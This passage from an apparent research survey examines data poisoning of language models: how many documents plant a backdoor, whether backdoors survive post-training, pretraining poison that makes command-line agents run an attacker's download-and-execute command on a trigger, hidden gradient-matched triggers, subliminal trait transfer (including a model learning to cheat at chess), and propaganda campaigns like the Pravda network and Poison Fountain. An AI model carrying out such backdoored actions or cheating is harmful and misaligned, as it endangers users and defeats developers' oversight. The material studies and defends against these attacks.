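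A developer can't use the theory to calculate a safe number of poisoned documents. The experiments behind it used higher poison rates than most backdoor research, and the step from the simplified learner to real language models rests on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work. The theory is still a good reason to distrust any scaling rule for poison tested under only one set of training conditions.

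### What 250 documents can't do

The October 2025 paper found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. People sometimes repeat this result as if 250 documents could corrupt any model in any way, and short summaries make this misreading easy. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, wrote under the same title that 250 documents can plant a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", without mentioning the largest size tested.

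The experiment supports only the narrower claim that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger by the end of pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B is about 31 times the size of the largest model tested. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behavior, such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety training. Earlier research had found such behavior harder to produce. Souly and colleagues did get models to comply with harmful requests, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data.

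The experiments also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In a small test on Pythia, fine-tuning the model to reply in English removed nearly all of the backdoor that made it reply in German.

Later experiments give more direct reasons for caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 250 documents never got an agent to run the attacker's command in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. These were single runs. The researchers also tested the models after clean post-training, so that training and the harder task could both have contributed to the failure. In fine-tuning tests by Bowen and colleagues, even 100 examples of flawed code produced a moderate version of the code backdoor in only one of four OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini.

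### Does poisoning favor the defender?

Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, partly because poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model and adapt to what they find.

This is convincing for the gibberish attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. Random tokens are also easy to spot, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages removes nearly all of them.

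But moving second helps the developer only if they know what to look for. In the largest model's data, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. An attacker who expects a filter to catch 90% of the poison can publish 2,500 documents instead of 250. Fluent false text is much harder to filter out than gibberish, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor. If the developer finds a backdoor after pretraining, starting again could be extremely expensive.

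Anthropic also argues that needing only a few poisoned documents is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting anything into the training data at all. It gives the example of an attacker who can guarantee the inclusion of one web page and could make that page longer. But lengthening one page doesn't seem equivalent to poisoning more pages. Many filters accept or reject whole pages, so a filter could remove all the poison in a long page at once. Souly and colleagues' own results also suggest that poison works better when it is spread over many training steps, though a developer might spread it anyway by splitting up and shuffling a long page.

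An attacker who can't guarantee inclusion may need many attempts to get each document into the training data, so the number of documents required matters a great deal. At the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, getting in 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, while getting in 155,000 documents, or 0.1% of the largest model's data, would take about 120 million.

The argument is weakest for fine-tuning. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker who finds work with one already has access to it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route's practicality less than that of poisoning through the web. If a few dozen examples are enough, as they were for Llama 3.1 8B, one person could write them all.

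## Backdoors that survive later training and reach an AI agent

Clean post-training might undo whatever an attacker planted in pretraining, as it did with most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first direct test of whether poisoning survives later training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to train the models as chatbots. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the chatbots write gibberish, another made them repeat confidential instructions from their prompts, and poison without any trigger biased their comparisons of products and facts. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, were poisoned.

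The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the chatbots answer harmful requests, failed. Post-training may have directly counteracted this backdoor, because it included many examples of safe replies to such requests. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, since the trigger often made them ramble.

All four attacks changed only what a chatbot writes. An agent also acts on a computer, so a backdoored agent can do damage before anyone reads its output.

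### A false rule about which command to run

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from web text to a working agent. They trained models from scratch using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. They then made these into command-line agents, which turn a request such as "find the log files changed today" into a computer command. They used only clean data for this post-training: about 150,000 example conversations, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and 200 command-line tasks to practice by trial and error.

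The attacker wants the agent to run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and immediately executes it. The command never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even years after the poisoning.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text. To use it, an attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other trigger was any file path that contains the name of a particular AI company. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's computers, so its own staff could set off the backdoor just by mentioning a file. (The researchers invented all the paths in the experiment.)

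They also used two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. An attacker can't know how the developer will later mark each speaker's turn, so these documents used 32 public formats and left out the one the finished agents used. Other documents stated a false rule in ordinary prose. For example, a note about a software update might mention in passing that the setup step for a certain folder now runs the attacker's command. A language model wrote these documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, including forum answers and manual pages.

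### How often the agents ran the command

The false rules worked much better than the imitated conversations. The table shows the results for the rules after the last stage of post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned.

| Parameters | File path, at least 1 success in 32 | File path, single try | Rare string, at least 1 success in 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
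| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and ran each request 32 times. For their main measure, they counted an attack as successful if the attacker's command appeared in at least one of the 32 answers. They chose this measure because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

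This measure can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

In the largest model, the rare string had a single-try success rate of 1.8%. If that rate applied equally to every request, the backdoor would work at least once in 32 tries on 44% of requests. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a few requests. On those requests the backdoor worked on about one try in six (1.8/10.5), and on the rest it didn't work in any of the 32 tries.

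The single-try rate is a better guide to the risk for one user on one occasion. It is low for the rare string but about half for the file path, which would be disastrous for the targeted company on either measure.

The random seed used in training also mattered a lot. The figures are averages over three models that differ only in this seed. For the file path, the main measure ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4 billion parameters, but from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion.

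With imitated conversations, the largest model scored 3.2% on the main measure for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. This is surprising, because conversations look much more like what the agent handles in use than prose does. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a habit of replying, and that thousands of clean conversations then overwrite it, while the prose teaches a supposed fact about which command a situation calls for, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

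Clean post-training even helped the attacker. For the file path in the largest model, the main measure rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the example conversations, and the two later stages hardly changed it. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet been trained to answer as an agent. The clean examples taught it to write commands, a skill the backdoor needed.

### Normal results on clean tests

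A developer running the usual tests would have found nothing wrong with these agents. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. As finished agents, they chose the right program for 67.2% of test commands, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and never produced the attacker's command on this test. When the researchers removed the rare string from requests designed to trigger the backdoor, the attacker's command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

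The file path had no equally close control. The requests containing it were mostly about setting up software, where downloading a script is natural, while the clean tests were ordinary command-line tasks. Some of the successes might therefore have come from the type of request rather than the path. Testing the same setup requests with another company's name in the path would settle this.

### How much poison the attack needs

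A poison rate of 0.1% here means 100 million tokens, or about half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, with the false rules and the rare string.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Documents | At least 1 success in 32 | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
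| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Each row is a single model, and the 20.0% comes from the most successful of the three models trained at that row's poisoning rate. The results in the bottom two rows are too close to tell which amount of poisoned data worked better. The backdoor survived in both, but a 0.07% success rate means it works about once in 1,400 tries.

For the more dangerous file path, the only smaller amount they tried in this model was 250 documents, which had no effect. The number needed could therefore be anywhere between 250 and half a million. The attack would be a serious threat near the low end of that range and nearly impossible near the high end. At Graf and colleagues' rate for web comments, half a million documents would take about 385 million attempts.

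### Why larger models might keep a backdoor but lose a preference

At a poison rate of 0.1%, larger models were more likely to run the attacker's command, but Graf and colleagues found that planted brand preferences faded more in larger models during instruction tuning. These results may not conflict, because Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found preferences that lasted in models of up to 7 billion.

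If the difference is real, the clean post-training data probably explain it. They never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the false rule, which a larger model can learn better. A preference has no trigger and affects the ordinary answers that post-training changes. Learning to write commands also makes a command backdoor more useful, while nothing in instruction tuning strengthens a bias towards Citroën. Testing this explanation would require planting both kinds of poison in the same models and giving them the same post-training.

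The trend with model size is less certain for the rare string. In one extra run, 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens produced a 20.8% success rate on the main measure in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The same number among 100 billion tokens produced a rate of 0.8% in the largest model. These are single runs with different amounts of clean text, but a strong effect of size should still have shown up.

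*Gaperon* (2025) gives some evidence from larger models. Its developers put two harmless triggers into the pretraining data of their own English-French models to make them switch languages. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time at 8 billion and 24 billion. Zhang and colleagues had recommended that developers run this kind of test on their own models.

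### Triggers that nobody wrote down

A developer who discovers a backdoor's trigger can search the training data for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that such a search would miss.

Their purpose was defensive. The owner of a dataset can prove that a company has trained on it by planting a secret that only a model trained on that dataset would know. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response. Putting both directly in the data would be simplest, but the company could find and remove them.

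Bouaziz and colleagues instead used gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, to compose other texts that push a model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret would. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels by small amounts but can't do the same with words, so the researchers treated each position in a text as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens. They adjusted the weights gradually and then drew real tokens from the result.

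They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning 0.003% of the training tokens (150,000 to 300,000 tokens). They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. This was true of 20% of the tokens for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. The scores were the same after further training on a billion clean tokens. But the clean text came from the same collection as the original data, so this further training wasn't much like the post-training that makes a chatbot.

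If a model ranks all five tokens of a response in its top 20, that is enough to prove that someone used the data. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so the chance that a clean model would do this is (20/49,136)⁵, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. A harmful backdoor would need more than a high ranking, because the model has to write the response.

The method also requires a trained model similar to the victim's and a lot of extra computing, which an earlier version by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) lists as a limitation. Knowing how the victim's model divides text into tokens helps, although the score was still 59% for the middle-sized model when the researchers got this wrong. According to the paper, the poison shares no sequence of tokens with the secret, but its printed example repeats several pieces of the response, which a developer who knew the response might find.

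The attack's biggest weakness is that the poisoned texts are nonsense. Bouaziz and colleagues found that a standard quality filter rated every one as low quality. They also report a perplexity of 8.6 and conclude that a perplexity filter would catch the texts too. A perplexity of 8.6 would be normal for fluent text, so the figure is probably the logarithm, which would make the perplexity about 5,400. They did not try to disguise the texts and leave that for later research.

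### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Poisoned data can also be coherent and look harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then tended to name the same animal as its favorite. *Phantom Transfer* and *Homeopathic Learning* build on this effect, which is called subliminal learning.

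The teacher is the model that writes the data, and the student is the model that trains on it. A simple example shows how a preference could pass from teacher to student. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. It answers questions about numbers with a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Someone makes a teacher by setting a to 1, which also changes its number answers from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting point then trains only on the number answers. Training raises a and b equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at ½, and the student's liking for owls rises from 0 to ½.

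If the student were a different model whose preference for owls was a − b, the same training would leave that preference at ½ − ½ = 0. Training on the numbers passes on the preference only when the parameters play the same roles in both models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let Δ be a small change that turns the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the answers to the number prompts respond to each parameter. The student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

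Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never starts by moving away from the teacher.

Later experiments mostly support the idea that transfer requires both models to come from the same base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and OLMo, an open model from another developer. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different small models. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting values and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. So a shared base isn't necessary, but without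 it the effect of number lists is usually tiny.

The transfer also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference by training a whole model, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA.

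*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor passed from a teacher model to student models through lists of numbers. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 of its number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name and never otherwise. In another experiment, training on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

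The main backdoor experiment gave the student both the written numbers and the probabilities that the teacher assigned to other possible tokens, which contain much more information. With only the written numbers, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists, and the backdoor's success rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

Someone who posts lists of numbers on the web is therefore unlikely to poison the next big model, because the attacker would need a copy of its base model, which doesn't exist yet when the developer collects the pretraining data. An attacker could more plausibly plant a backdoor in a popular open model, use it to generate a useful-looking dataset, and offer the dataset to people who fine-tune the same model. A company could also pass on an unwanted behavior by accident if it trains a model on text from another version that has that behavior.

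Poison hidden in ordinary sentences may transfer between different families of models more easily than poison hidden in numbers. Tang and colleagues note that the poison in Draganov and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* carried preferences from one family to another. Sentences can contain faint hints of meaning that survive filtering, and a list of numbers has much less room for them.

### Which defenses work

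The agent experiment really tested only one defense, clean post-training, and it failed. Hu and colleagues discuss filtering the pretraining data but didn't try it. They expect filtering to be difficult because the false rules read like normal technical writing and the file path is an ordinary string.

In the standard subliminal learning experiment, researchers remove every explicit mention of the trait from the training data, but the student model still acquires it. According to Nief and colleagues, an earlier study eliminated the effect by skipping the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. This requires access to the teacher, which the victim of an attack usually wouldn't have. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies the acquired trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student, without needing the training data.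 This is promising for developers who fine-tune a model they trust, but it can't help with a backdoor from pretraining, because there is no clean earlier version to compare with.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before the computer carries it out. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. They didn't test these measures either, but a rule against running scripts from unapproved addresses would have blocked every successful attack in their experiment, because each one had to include the attacker's address. The rule would be less useful for an agent that writes software, because a backdoor could make the agent add a subtle security flaw to the code without running a suspicious command. It is not yet known whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor that flexible.

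## Open campaigns to poison AI: the Pravda network and Poison Fountain

In the experiments above, researchers poisoned models they had built or adapted themselves. Outside the laboratory, many analysts suspect a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda (Russian for "truth") of trying to feed false claims to other people's models. An anonymous campaign called Poison Fountain openly asks website owners to help spoil AI training data.

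### A news network with almost no readers

The Pravda network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that by early 2025 the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries.

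The sites only copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. That averages about 730 articles a day, although the rate had fallen to about 100 by June 2026.

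The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year for the whole Pravda network is an extrapolation by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, which measured an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours. Its sample left out some of the busiest sites, so the true number may be higher. In NewsGuard's own test, chatbots cited 92 of the network's articles, which doesn't support its claim that these millions of articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

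Hardly anyone reads the sites. One of the main English ones averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

### Is AI the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites were meant for machines to read, because they publish far more than their readership could justify and their pages are awkward for people to use. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network repeats some of Dougan's invented stories, but that doesn't mean he speaks for it.

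A failed propaganda site would also have few readers. The network started seven months before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots were probably not the original reason for it. The operators may have wanted to rank highly in search engines or to impress whoever pays them. Some people do find the articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found 919 outside websites that linked to it within a year.

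The evidence of intent is more direct for a separate Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarizes leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. One plan aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. This makes it more plausible that Pravda's operators now have AI in mind as well, but that is still an inference.

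### A third of answers, or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a malicious user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (34%) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

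Only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those answers debunked the story. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore had no visible connection to the network. This may be partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources, but the claims were also available elsewhere, since Pravda copies everything it publishes.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, linked to Pravda, but only four used the link to support a falsehood.

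The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, and it was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbot to answer yes or no. They used no malicious prompts. NewsGuard didn't publish its results by type of prompt, but suppose the chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 35% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malicious ones. The average would be 33%, even though the chatbots did no worse on neutral questions than in the academic test.

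The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Under their scoring, an answer about "conflicting reports" might not count. Five of their 13 questions also came from NewsGuard's report, and they ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published it, when a chatbot searching the web could find the debunking.

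### Topics that nobody else covers

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a topic returns whatever exists, however bad it is. Links to Pravda appeared in none of the 96 answers to their three questions about well-known claims, in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure stories that only Pravda carried.

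They treat this as evidence against deliberate manipulation, or "LLM grooming". They argue that if grooming worked, the links would turn up for all kinds of questions. This doesn't quite follow, because a flood of articles would have the most effect on topics that few other sources cover. Their better argument is that a campaign designed to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But that argument is about the operators' intentions, and the user gets the same false answer whether or not the manipulation was deliberate.

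For its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, which here are claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets don't cover. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

These figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude quoted the Russian defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. This good answer still counts towards the 70%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral's answers ranged from no evidence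 of a Russian capture to a plain yes.

### Other tests from 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In July, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Some of the improvement must be because the new test left out the malicious prompts used in the audit.

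Under NPR's strict scoring, an answer passed only if it corrected the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story supposedly published by the French magazine *Le Point* because it attributed the story to the magazine and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

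The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos tested five models in three languages on 50 of the outlet's claims. *AI Manipulation* (Miller) gives the total as 3,000 answers. Of these, 16.6% endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected or debunked it. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model that was never the public ChatGPT, and Mistral replied that its finished products have protections the raw model lacks.

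| Test | Claims | Answers | Counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | Spread by Pravda; a third of prompts malicious | 450 | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Mixed; yes-or-no questions | 416 | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | From one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | Endorsed it or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
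| NPR, July 2026 | Recent and from three countries | 180 | Anything short of a full debunk | about 25% |
| GDI, 2026 | No mainstream coverage | 256 | Any repetition, even to question it | 70–71% |

None of these rates measures how often ordinary users get propaganda, because researchers chose all the questions. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that users in the EU get 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine per month. It multiplies a rough estimate of the number of news questions about Ukraine by 18%, the share of such answers in a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The number of questions is probably too low, since it assumes one visit per person per month, but nobody knows whether the 18% holds for the questions people actually ask. When NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, the chatbots cited Pravda for only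 two.

### Looked up or learned?

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda story because it found the page while answering or because its model learned the story in training. NewsGuard discussed both without distinguishing between them, but only the first is easy to undo.

The dates show that retrieval was responsible in many cases. When NewsGuard asked about a staged video of Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so the chatbot must have looked the article up. The same reasoning applies to most of the claims NPR tested, the oldest of which first appeared about seven months before the test.

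There is much less evidence that Pravda has affected models through training. DFRLab found 37 articles from the main English site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, which has about two billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab couldn't check whether a model had memorized the articles, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of them existed.

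That model completed an RT article about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. So Russian state propaganda has reached the training data of at least one large model. DFRLab writes that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models on Russian foreign policy. But a model that can recite an article from its opening sentence won't necessarily state the article's claims as fact when asked about them.

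Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* gives a much larger count, nearly two million Pravda-related documents in Common Crawl for 2024 alone, but it is unreliable. Its data series starts in 2013, nine years before the network did. Over two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and many of them probably came from unrelated newspapers with similar names, such as *Ukrainska Pravda* and Slovakia's *Pravda*.

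The best evidence that state media can influence a model through training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, for long passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the state. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those searched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text and gave it standard English post-training. After the model was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

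This bias survived post-training, whereas most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments didn't. One possible reason is that the post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese. Messing, a co-author, later repeated some of the tests on current commercial models. All of these models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and they completed phrases from state media far more often than the older models had.

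Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, since China's government writes these articles mainly for its own citizens. A deliberate campaign might have the same effect, but it would need to supply a comparable share of a model's training data on a subject, which is easier in languages with little text online.

### Blocking the sites

Some developers now remove the network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports excluding the Pravda domains and websites under EU sanctions from pretraining. But the network keeps adding domains, and the original sources of its articles stay online.

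GDI tested a similar defense for retrieval by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But blocking sites doesn't add reliable sources where few exist, and the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a benefit.

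Reliable publishers may be making the voids bigger by blocking crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied state-funded media in English web archives used to train language models. Among pages from state-funded media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers. The 93% includes Voice of America, which was reclassified in 2025, but with the 2022 classification the figure is still 82%. State-funded media made up only 0.19% of pages in the archives in 2025, so the change matters most for subjects that few others write about.

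### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, openly asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data. According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the organizers work in the AI industry. The person who told the news site about the campaign worked for a major US technology company and asked for anonymity. The campaign's statement of purpose cites Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who warns that AI could threaten humanity.

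The Register reports that the October 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues inspired the campaign, because it seemed to show that a few malicious documents can degrade a model. This misreads the result, since the models in the experiment wrote gibberish only after a trigger. Making models worse in general would take far more faulty material.

It would also have to get past the developers' filters, which can block the campaign's own address. Website owners could serve the material from their own domains instead, but if many copied the same samples, deduplication would remove most of the copies.

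An outsider would struggle to measure any effect, because AI companies rarely disclose which pages they train on and a model can get worse for many reasons. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a separate group of volunteers that did get a visible result. False posts by this Reddit community, which has 46,000 followers, once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on current web pages, so the error almost certainly came from retrieving the posts, not from training on them.

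If Poison Fountain worked, it would first harm people who use the models. A programmer who relied on a wrong answer would suffer directly, while the company might never hear about it. Some supporters see the loss of trust as the goal. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News thread about the campaign, one commenter wrote that it "cannot come soon enough", and another argued that making AI worse for a while would buy time for real action. But users lose trust only if they notice the errors, so subtler poison is more likely to harm them without making them more cautious.

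Another commenter compared the campaign to copy protection, which would spare companies that pay for their data. That comparison fits Nightshade better, since Nightshade is meant to discourage unlicensed training. The developers of Iocaine, a program that feeds nonsense to crawlers, hope to make scraping unprofitable so that crawlers stop overloading websites (Alden, 2026, *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*). Poison Fountain's organizers, however, object to AI itself, so a company couldn't satisfy them by paying for data or crawling less aggressively.

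### How sophisticated the campaigns are

Both campaigns are crude compared with the laboratory attacks. Pravda's articles state their false claims openly, and there is no known evidence of hidden triggers or text optimized against a particular model. The network relies mainly on mass copying, translation and search engine optimization, which are all older than chatbots.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice may be more skilled. Nilsson-Julien reports that a Demos researcher said hundreds of small technical details make the foundation's pages more visible to AI systems. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that propagandists have always manipulated the web. In its view, Demos showed only that chatbots accepted invented stories about one time in six when asked leading questions. That is a fair criticism of the claim about intent, though the chatbots did fail. The commercial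 skills are spreading. Miller counts more than 50 companies that help clients get their content into AI answers, a business known as generative engine optimization.

The Social Design Agency's leaked plans are more ambitious than anything Pravda does. They include copies of Wikipedia and fake think tanks that mix real academic research with propaganda. Such pages could pass quality filters and source checks that would reject a copied Telegram post. But these are only plans, and a contractor has good reason to make them sound impressive. Simpler methods can also work. If no reliable outlet has written about a village, a copied press release can be enough to influence what an AI model says about it.

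## Altered medical scans and satellite images

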